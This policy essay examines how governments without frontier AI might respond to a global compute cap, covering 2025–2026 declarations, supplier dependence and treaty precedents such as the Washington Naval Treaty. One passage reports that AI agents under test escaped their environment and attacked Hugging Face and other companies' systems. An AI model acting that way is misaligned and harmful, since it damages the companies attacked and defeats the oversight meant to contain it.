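The most detailed plan for latecomers to develop advanced AI together is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by 29 experts including Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It argues that mid-sized economies face a choice between dependency and weakness, because a state that adopts American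 or Chinese models gives a foreign government power over its economy, and a state that avoids them falls behind.

Their answer is to build frontier models jointly. Running a model costs more as the number of users in each country grows, but training it costs the same however many countries share the result. Ten governments can therefore split a bill that none of them could pay alone. Members would combine their data centres, expert-labelled data and researchers. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries, although members would have to persuade many of them to leave American employers.

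Abecassis and colleagues say that time is short. They project that the hardware and electricity for the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that such projections are unreliable. Latecomers would face a higher price and a smaller pool of talent. A partnership that had just paid that price would have strong reasons to oppose a low cap on compute. Abecassis and colleagues also expect joint models to give members more weight in negotiations over AI rules, so governments might build first partly to have something to bargain with.

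In *Access is Not Safety*, two contributors, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, have since described the obstacles more frankly. They put Europe's working AI compute at roughly a tenth of America's and expect a large gap until at least 2030. They hope newer methods will let data centres in several countries share one training run, but nobody has yet shown that the most attractive of these methods work at the size of the largest models. Meanwhile, the EU's commitments have shrunk. In February 2025 it spoke of 20 billion euros for very large AI data centres, but the tender that opened in July 2026 offers up to 10 billion in public money, according to Brookings.

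Most developing countries have weaker prospects than Europe. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that high public debt leaves their governments little money for AI industries, and recommends that they adopt the technology instead. Business Standard's *India's AI moment* reports that even India's Economic Survey found that closing the frontier gap could be prohibitively expensive. The future stake is therefore a serious motive for a few larger economies with money and engineers, and mostly an aspiration elsewhere. Aspirations still influence votes, but governments can trade them away more easily than data center campuses already under construction.

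### Staying on good terms with the supplier

A country can host data centres without controlling them. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes where the machines are, who owns them and who makes their chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48 percent of them, measured by investment. Even national projects often rely on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

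In June 2026 Europe learned how quickly a supplier can withdraw access to AI. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how Anthropic gave European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. The department lifted the order on 1 July.

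Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that Europe should build its own models, but a government could just as reasonably decide to avoid antagonising the United States. A state that campaigned for a compute cap would risk its chip licences for a treaty that President Trump would probably refuse to sign.

The United States has also considered asking for exclusivity. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips, minerals and AI supply chains. Under the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording would also cover independent projects by middle powers. It would easily cover a group formed to limit compute. Reuters could not establish whether the department would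 send the letter.

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks middle powers should make the most of this dependence. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and he advises democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to its best models and military technology. Since catching up looks very hard, he recommends that, rather than build frontier models, they host secure data centres for American companies, use American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and buy large stakes in the companies. To make the guarantees credible, they should also be visibly ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He concedes that this threat is far outside what governments would now consider.

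A pause plays only a small part in Davidson's plan. He thinks middle powers should demand one if the United States seemed on course for total dominance, but that it would only delay that outcome and Washington might refuse. A government that followed his advice would become an investor itself, with data centres and shares in American developers, and would have much more to lose from a cap than it does today.

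Brookings is warier of relying on one patron. It wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to keep buying from both the United States and China, and to preserve a real choice between them by pooling money and public purchasing in areas such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends a similar approach, "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each layer, from minerals to applications, and then spreads its purchases among more suppliers. Governments that followed either plan would want their suppliers to keep competing for customers, and a cap negotiated between the two powers could reduce that competition.

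For developing countries, the alternative supplier is China. In July 2026, 29 states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a body China had proposed a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted ten African and twelve Asian signatories, as well as Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, a small number for so many countries.

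In September Xi also offered the BRICS countries a Chinese-led community for open-source AI, help with building and using language models, and a shared cloud platform, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. The summit's declaration mentioned neither the community nor the platform, which suggests that some members were reluctant. China can raise both again when it chairs the group in 2027.

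Free models are probably the most valuable part of the offer. Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them, and no government can switch off a copy that somebody already has. But the next, better version needs another large training run. A hospital in Addis Ababa that uses a Chinese model therefore has some interest in Chinese companies continuing to train, although neither it nor the Ethiopian state owns a frontier data centre. A cap on training runs would stop these free improvements, or at least slow them to the pace that better algorithms allow.

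A state that accepts the offer can still support limits. Kenya and Kazakhstan joined the Chinese organisation, and both were among the 20 countries behind a September declaration calling for mandatory safety testing of frontier models. Dependence mainly gives a state a reason not to contradict its supplier. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, the dependence that now keeps other governments quiet would push them to sign.

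### What a cap on the largest runs would cost a latecomer

Supporters of a cap have a good reply to the arguments about exclusion and future plans. Almost no country without a frontier developer is close to a frontier training run, so a limit on only the largest runs would not restrict latecomers for years. Officials in India's IT ministry come close to saying this. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that they told the Press Trust of India that the country has no reason to pause its research because it is not at the frontier, where the problem lies. They were defending India's own work and did not object to a pause by the leading companies.

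Whether the reply is right depends mostly on the threshold. The Indian government gave Sarvam 4,096 chips to train its main model, which the opinion piece in The Indian Express puts at about a fiftieth of what a frontier model uses. The table shows how long that allotment and two larger ones would take to reach two possible limits, the 10²⁴ FLOP in both published drafts and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. It assumes every chip is an H100 that uses 8-bit arithmetic and is busy half the time, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. This overstates the speed of India's mixed national pool.

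| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's allotment (4,096) | 2.8 days | 3.9 years |
| IndiaAI Mission's whole pool (45,000) | 6 hours | 4 months |
| One planned EU site (100,000) | 2.8 hours | 2 months |

The reply works for India if the limit is the size of Grok 4's training run. The cap would not constrain Sarvam, and the government would reach it only by devoting its whole national compute pool to one model for months. India's largest runs would take five to six years to grow fiftyfold if they doubled in size each year, or about two and a half years if they grew fivefold a year, as recent frontier runs have. During that time the leaders could not pull further ahead by using more compute, and the price of entry that worries Abecassis and colleagues would rise more slowly. Such a cap would be better for India than no cap, provided India could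 still buy or download good models.

The reply fails if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. The Indian company Sarvam would reach that limit in under three days with its allotment of chips, and a pooled European project would be illegal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Sarvam would also need American and Chinese approval for any run that took its chips more than about 40 minutes at the same rate. A cap on chip stocks at present holdings would be even worse for a country with hardly any chips, because it would prohibit even its first large data centre.

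The reply also assumes that the rule ends or comes up for renegotiation before latecomers reach the limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states could no longer make renewal depend on progress in disarmament. A government that expects to reach a compute cap within a decade would have good reason to ask for an expiry date and a vote on any extension.

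## How governments have sided in 2025 and 2026

No government has yet had to vote on a compute cap, but since early 2025 governments have had several chances to sign declarations on weaker measures. The lists of signatories allow a rough check of both arguments. If investment decides a state's side, the governments asking for tighter control of AI should mostly be those that have put little public money into it. If states without compute want access more than limits, most of them should be absent from such requests and should sign on where a supplier has something to offer.

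At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The list of signatories is little help in comparing investor and non-investor states, because the statement was mostly about access, openness and the environment, and a government could endorse it whether or not it was an investor. The declarations of autumn 2026 are more useful. They followed a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into real companies' systems, and the first was about controlling the companies that build such agents.

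### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text and the first signatures. The signatories want companies to carry out mandatory tests before releasing models and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

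The Call falls well short of a compute cap. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, so states would meet only once a worrying model existed, whereas a cap would stop the training run from starting. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage, notes that the signatories did not ask anyone to block or slow research. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds. A government with a very large data-centre campus could sign without giving up any chips, and American and Chinese companies would do most of the extra testing.

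The proposed institution has more bearing on a cap, because an agency whose inspectors could verify what developers do would supply much of what a cap needs. The signatories have at least agreed to explore one. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, inside the UN system, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body just for being under the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, because he finds those groups more focused than the UN.

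Press reports differ on how many countries signed. DCNews counted 22 states, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The Finnish list has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have signed before the Dutch government published the text a day later.

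The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven are in Europe, and six of those, including the two initiators, are Nordic or Baltic. Kenya and South Africa are the only African countries, and none are in Latin America.

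Most of the countries with large AI industries did not sign the Call at its launch. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, and Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian-language report, added South Korea. No permanent member of the UN Security Council signed at the launch. The Call remains open for other leaders to endorse, so more may have signed since.

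### France writes its own text

France was not among the first signatories and had still not signed on 24 September, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). According to the article, this should not be read as opposition in principle, and some of the absent countries might prefer to initiate a text rather than sign someone else's.

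On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The five besides France had all signed the September Call, which the Paris Call cites approvingly. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to independent testing under national authorities. They name loss of control among the risks.

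Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies also promised ways to shut their models down, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué.

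Some governments attended the meeting but did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report, listed the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone among the participants, along with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and said he would put AI high on the G20's agenda in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Neither leader was hostile to the subject, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a government opposes testing, let alone a cap.

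### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days later, on 15 November, the United States gathered signatures for the San Francisco Declaration, which has a different purpose. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, all members of the American-led Pax Silica initiative. In the opening of the text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and announce a shared vision of growth led by "super intelligence". The American government now uses that term for AI in general, so it does not mean here what MIRI means by superintelligence.

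The signatories proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI itself. This agenda favours building more. A government could in theory promise all this and still accept a training-run cap, but a stock cap would be hard to reconcile with the growth the signatories say they want.

VOA reported that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. This commitment could also help governments enforce a cap on chips. They would first need to know where the chips had gone, and police and customs services that had spent years tracking smuggled hardware would be better prepared to find them.

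Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the Declaration a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing a Financial Times interview with Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge. It is unclear whether they did. China's foreign ministry responded to the Declaration by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Beijing can make its own offers to the same countries, and a government that values both suppliers might hesitate to sign.

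### Fourteen states compared

The table shows the two lists beside each state's public stake. The ratings are rough judgements. "High" means the state or companies it controls account for much of the national investment and could not get out quickly. "Middling" covers large subsidies, or shares that are modest relative to the economy or easy to sell. The rest are "low". Counting subsidies for ordinary chip factories would raise the ratings of Germany and India.

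| State | Public stake | Signed the Call (September 2026) | Signed the Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | High | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | High | No | No |
| China | High | No | No |
| Singapore | Middling | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | Middling | No | Yes |
| United States | Middling | No | Yes |
| Japan | Middling | No | Yes |
| France | Middling | No, but signed the Paris Call | No |
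| Australia | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Low | No | Yes |
| India | Low | No | Yes |
| Germany | Low | Yes | Expected to |
| Norway | Low | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Low | Yes | No |

Four of the six states with a low stake signed the Call, compared with two of the other eight. This gives some support to the idea that investment decides whether a state signs, but the result depends heavily on which states are in the table. If Nigeria and Brazil, neither of which signed at the launch, replaced Kenya and Norway, only two of the six low-stake states would be signatories. Only 20 of the UN's 193 members signed, though most have hardly any public money in AI. This is roughly what one would expect from the second case, but the rest may also not have been asked. Stubb and Støre had their signatures ready before the launch, and they presumably began with governments they knew well.

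The UAE fits the investment prediction worst. It has about the largest stake of any state relative to its economy, yet its foreign minister signed the Call. The UAE probably signed because the Call did not threaten anything it owns. Tested models would run in Abu Dhabi's data centres just as well as untested ones, and a host that depends on foreign trust may gain from appearing responsible. If Stubb and Støre had asked for a stock cap, the UAE would have been among the states with the most to lose. Its signature is therefore good evidence that supporting the Call does not mean supporting a cap.

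The UAE has meanwhile moved closer to Washington. It attended the first Pax Silica summit in December 2025 but, like the Netherlands, did not sign the declaration there, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*. Eleven months later it was one of the ten signatories in San Francisco, and it also signed the Call that autumn.

Singapore also signed both. GIC, one of its two big state investors, took part in the same Anthropic funding round as Qatar's fund, so the government has something to lose if frontier developers lose value. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained his signature by saying that AI's risks cross borders and that safeguards will therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He paired this with a wish to use AI for Singapore's benefit. A small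 trading state has reasons to want both the technology and rules that all its partners accept, and neither list forced Wong to choose. (The newspaper called Singapore the only Asian signatory, which overlooks Kazakhstan and the Gulf states. It was the only one from East or South-East Asia.)

India has a small public stake, yet it stayed off the Call and signed the Declaration, the opposite of what the investment prediction implies. This fits the second case better, since the Declaration offers partnership with the main supplier of chips and the Indian government has long worried about rules that would freeze the gap in capabilities. The fit is imperfect, because a government concerned only with access had little to object to in the Call. Its signatories wrote that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and they asked for expertise to reach every region. India's silence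 could mean that it distrusts any verification body that others design, or that it did not want to annoy Washington in the week of an important summit.

### Washington, home companies and fear

Who signed may depend less on public money than on other differences between states, such as alignment with Washington. Seven of the ten states that signed the Declaration, counting the United States, did not sign the Call. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that President Trump had vowed two days before the launch not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. A government that wanted to please him therefore had good reason not to sign.

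But several American partners signed the Call. Norway joined Pax Silica on 6 May, according to Norwegian Government's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* (2026), and its prime minister launched the Call four months later. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cited the Financial Times, and all but Greece signed the Call. Germany and Norway signed even though they rely on the United States for their defence, as do Japan and South Korea, which did not sign. Alignment with Washington may explain some individual absences, but it cannot explain the overall pattern. It would probably matter much more for a real cap, because Washington would care far more about who signed.

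The home industry is another possible explanation. The United States, China, France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India all have companies that build large models or hope to, and none of the seven signed the Call. But Canada has Cohere, Germany has Black Forest Labs, and the UAE trains its own models, and all three signed. The Paris Call is a better test because companies could sign it themselves. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed while the United States did not. Sakana AI of Tokyo and Synthesia of London signed without the Japanese and British governments, and Domyn, an Italian developer, signed although Italy had signed neither text. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google and Meta stayed away. At least some developers were more willing than their governments to promise testing, so company lobbying alone is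 unlikely to have kept those governments off the lists. A company that already tests its models gives up little by promising to do so, but it might still fight hard against a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Fear of the technology probably explains the timing of the launch. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the signatories referred to cases of this kind. In the two weeks before the launch, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for a slower pace. Fear explains less well which governments signed, because they had all seen the same news. Britain did not sign, although it has one of the most experienced public bodies for testing frontier models and probably understands the danger better than most of the 20 signatories.

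A state's international standing seems to matter too. Only five of the 19 countries in the G20 signed the Call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. A large state can hope to write the rules itself, and several of those that stayed out were trying to. France had its Paris Call and Britain its G20 presidency, while the United States and China were dealing with each other directly. Smaller states have fewer chances to convene anyone and lose nothing by joining a text that a neighbour has written. Standing would explain why France and Britain stayed out, which neither public investment nor dependence on a supplier explains well. It could also delay a cap, since several governments might favour one in principle and still spend years disputing whose conference should negotiate it.

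### The Security Council, Barbados and Shenzhen

The United States opposed international control of AI before the Call. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any effort by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. Trump said much the same in his speech to the General Assembly a year later. Either power could veto a limit in the Council, so a cap would require a treaty that both chose to sign or one made without them.

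France convened the Council's meeting on AI of 23 September 2026. According to ChannelNews, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for stronger safeguards without delay and for worldwide governance of AI through the UN and with companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also spoke, and suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, then building evaluation and verification systems so that states could check each other's commitments. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and a way to report serious incidents. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had publicly urged the industry to slow down, but the measures ChannelNews quoted did not include a limit on compute.

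UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the Call and, at a meeting in Barbados, asked for an international framework by 2027, the year Britain chairs the G20. His request does not show how governments have sided, because he speaks for the UN and not for any member state, and a framework could consist entirely of testing standards.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have both dismissed calls to slow AI development for the sake of safety, Mesazhi reported in September. Their talks have focused on preventing accidents between them. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, VOA reported that officials also planned to discuss how to manage misuse of the technology, and that warnings about AI incidents still depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly. The pledges that followed were mostly symbolic.

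Each government would have a reason to refuse a cap even if it sold every share and data centre it owned, because it fears that the other would keep going. Protecting its investments may also partly explain China's refusal. Testing systems and warning channels require little trust because neither side has to stop doing anything, but a cap requires a great deal of trust or very good verification. The two powers could not yet reliably notify each other of an accident, let alone verify each other's training runs.

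### Whether any government has asked for a number

A government that proposed a numerical cap that would also bind itself would reveal much more about its position than one that only signed the Call. The September Call contains no such figure, and neither BetaKit nor Libnanews mentioned one in its account of the Paris Call. The published numerical caps come from Miotti and MIRI. A minister from a small state may have asked for one in a speech that few newspapers covered.

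Governments have put FLOP thresholds into domestic law to trigger extra duties, not to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A training run the size of Grok 4's, fifty times the threshold, would trigger these duties but would still be legal. Extending a rule like this to other countries would be much easier than agreeing on a cap. Once inspectors were used to counting FLOP, though, a later treaty could turn the threshold into a limit.

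In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that set numerical limits on how much AI compute many other countries could buy. It let the United States and 18 close partners buy freely, kept China and other embargoed states out, and limited most of the remaining countries to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. A country could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security standards. The European Commission objected publicly because the rule restricted some EU members and not others. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

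The rule would have limited five of the nine foreign signatories of the San Francisco Declaration: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Their membership of Pax Silica may serve partly as insurance, since a recognised partner is less likely to be restricted if a later president brings the rule back. It would also be natural for these governments to distrust any proposed cap until they knew who had drafted the allowances and how much compute the drafters had kept for themselves.

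## Grandfathering: exempting compute that already exists

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists when a new rule begins, or allotting limits in proportion to it. A limit on compute must start from some date and quantity, and a government that has just paid for a large data center campus will care a great deal about both. Investor states have an obvious motive to ask for grandfathering, and earlier treaties suggest that such states often get some of it. But under a fixed cap, any compute that one owner keeps reduces what other states can have.

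An owner could ask for a full exemption, under which the cap would apply only to chips installed after the agreement starts and nobody would have to switch anything off. Short of that, negotiators could give every state a quota in proportion to its baseline, meaning the quantity of compute it had on an agreed date. Owners would then all cut by the same proportion and keep their shares. A state that was halfway through building would want its unfinished sites added to the baseline, since a count of running chips would leave out most of the money it had committed.

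A state might also accept the common limit but ask for more time to reach it, or comply on time and ask for compensation. Other members could pay the compensation or, where the compute is privately owned, the state could pay the owners itself. Extra time and money are easier to concede than a larger allowance because they don't take compute away from another signatory, though extra time delays the benefit of the cap and someone has to fund the compensation.

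### A cap of 80 and four states

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which state A has 70, B has 20, C has 10 and D has none. A and B are each building another 30. Governments agree to cap the total at 80 and then have to divide those 80 units.

| State | Installed | Being built | Share of population | Quota by installed stock | Quota if construction counts | Quota by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
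| A | 70 | 30 | 5% | 56 | 50 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 1% | 16 | 25 | 0.8 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 20% | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 74% | 0 | 0 | 59.2 |

If the limit is divided in proportion to installed compute, each state keeps 80% of what it has. Counting compute under construction raises the baseline to 160, so each state gets half of what it has and is building.

A does best if only installed chips count. B wants construction included, which would let it grow from 20 to 25 while total world compute fell by a fifth. C is building nothing, so including construction would halve its compute, and it would side with A. D gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to prefer either rule.

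C and D would both rather allocate quotas by population, since together they have 94 percent of the people and 10 percent of the compute. A could hardly accept this, because it would have to sell or switch off 66 of its 70 units. At least at first, the rule would also cut compute far more than anyone had agreed to. A and B would be down to 4.8 units together, C has only 10 of the 16 units it would be allowed, and D has none, so the world would run on 14.8 units until C and D bought more. If D instead leased its unused quota to A, the rule would mostly affect who pays whom.

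The numbers for A are plausible. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, and it has about 4 percent of the world's people. Climate negotiators have discussed narrowing a similar gap through "contraction and convergence", in which quotas begin in proportion to existing emissions and move over decades towards equal shares per person. Halfway along that path, the four states would have quotas of 30, 8.4, 12 and 29.6. A would still have lost more than half of its compute, but over a period of years.

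A full exemption doesn't fit this cap. If all four states keep the compute they have, the total is 100 units, so no cap below 100 is possible. If they also keep what they are building, the agreement would allow 160 units, 60 percent more than the world has today. Exempting only A would leave 10 units for the other three states, and B and C would have to give up two-thirds of their chips. Exempting both A and B would use 90 units, which is over the cap.

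If the cap were instead set above the present total, at 120, everybody could keep their chips and 20 units would be left over. B would want those units for its unfinished sites and D would want them for its first data centre. Owners who insist on a full exemption are therefore asking for a limit on growth, even if it is called something else in the agreement.

### Battleships in 1921

The closest precedent for such a bargain concerned warships. After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued large naval programmes, and Britain felt forced to match them. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships, the largest warships. He wanted to scrap those under construction and hold the American, British and Japanese fleets to a ratio of 10:10:6. Dickinson College's *Washington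 Naval Conference* (2020) quotes the historian George Herring as saying that Hughes called for scrapping sixty-six ships.

The ratio depended on what counted as existing strength. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation put the real ratio for Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. The American method reportedly counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were. The United States had the largest building programme, and by one contemporary estimate this method left Japan nearer to 50 than to 60 percent of the American fleet. Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent to win a war in the western Pacific. The chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overrode his officers and accepted 60. In return he obtained Article XIX, which barred the three powers from building new fortifications on specified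 Pacific islands. This compensated Japan with security, without requiring any power to give up a ship.

Kato would not give up the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but Japanese newspapers insisted that the navy had already commissioned it. Schoolchildren had collected some of the money to build it, so the Japanese public cared about it for reasons largely unrelated to its tonnage.

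Navy General Board, a naval-history site that draws on the American diplomatic record, describes what followed. The talks reached deadlock on 30 November. On 12 December Hughes, Kato and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, met at Hughes's home, where Hughes said that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build. The United States then claimed the right to finish two ships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable, asked for two new ships of a very large design, and settled for two of 35,000 tons. The final treaty allowed five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed, including two on which work had not begun.

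In exchange, the Americans and British agreed to scrap six older ships between them. By the treaty's figures, the swap added 25,200 tons to the American fleet and took 21,500 tons from the British one, so total tonnage hardly changed. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report of December 1921, printed Hughes's official explanation that the difference in tonnage was small, but that keeping the *Mutsu* would give Japan two ships of the latest design, and the United States needed something equally modern to preserve the ratio. Compute negotiators could easily face the same problem, because a campus of the newest chips might be a small part of the world's total and still worry a rival more than a much larger number of old chips.

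The newspaper also described the two American ships as about 90 percent complete. Hughes later exchanged one of them, the *Washington*, for the *West Virginia*, because he thought the country should finish the ship it had spent the most on. Owners of half-finished data centres will make the same argument. Past spending is a poor reason to finish a project, but governments that abandon one have to explain the waste to voters.

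The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) combined several kinds of grandfathering. It named each ship that a country could keep and set a separate ceiling for the fleets that would eventually replace them, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Some countries began above their ceilings, with France at 124 percent of its limit and Britain, even after its swap, at 106 percent. No country had to scrap this excess at once. Countries could generally replace a ship only when it was twenty years old, and then only within the ceiling, so the excess would disappear as the fleets aged.

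The treaty also let each country convert two of its condemned ships into aircraft carriers rather than break them up. A compute agreement could similarly let the owner of a frontier training site keep the machines for other work.

The naval treaty is an imperfect precedent for compute because all five signatories already had battleships, so none of them was in D's position. The governments also owned the ships they gave up, so they did not have to buy out private shareholders.

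### Unfinished factories and a date already past

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with unfinished plants more neatly. It based each country's limits on ozone-destroying chemicals on what the country had produced and consumed in 1986. The Soviet Union objected because this baseline ignored factories it was still building under its five-year plan. Article 2(6) let a country add the output of such a factory to its 1986 production if the factory was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, and provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987. The country also had to finish the factory by the end of 1990, and the extra output could not raise its yearly consumption of the chemicals above half a kilogram per person.

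These conditions would transfer to data centres fairly well. A host could count halls it had contracted for before the cut-off, but not a campus it had only announced. A deadline for completion would stop governments from reserving space indefinitely. The limit per person would matter most for a small, rich state like B, whose quota of 25 under the construction rule would give it a hundred times as much compute per head as C. But the scale is different, because the other main producers in the treaty were not asking for an exception like the one for the Soviet factories, whereas almost every big owner of AI chips has more on order. In the example, A and B would both qualify, raising the baseline from 100 to 160.

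The protocol also let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay compliance for ten years, so the extra time went to the countries with the least to dismantle. Negotiators on compute could equally give D time to grow or A a grace period, but a cap that did both would take a long time to limit anything.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers on a single criterion, that each first tested a weapon before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could qualify by rushing to test. The rule was also easy to apply, since nuclear tests are hard to hide and it required no inventory of weapons.

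The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted five nuclear-armed states without limiting the size of their arsenals. The world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 40,000 when the treaty opened to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A compute agreement written this way might allow large training runs only in states whose developers had already completed one by a set date. If the qualifying size were 10²⁵ FLOP, Saudi Arabia would qualify because of Aramco's Metabrain, while India, as far as is publicly known, would not. The leading states could then train as much as they liked. A government that wanted the cap because it feared those states would gain almost nothing, so the agreement would also have to limit the exempt states.

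### Whether owners need an exemption from a training-run cap

Not every cap that costs investors money gives them a reason to demand grandfathering. A cap on the compute used in a training run leaves every chip lawful, so the owner of a data centre has no hardware to exempt. The owner does lose customers who want to train models above the cap, and could ask for compensation or a higher threshold.

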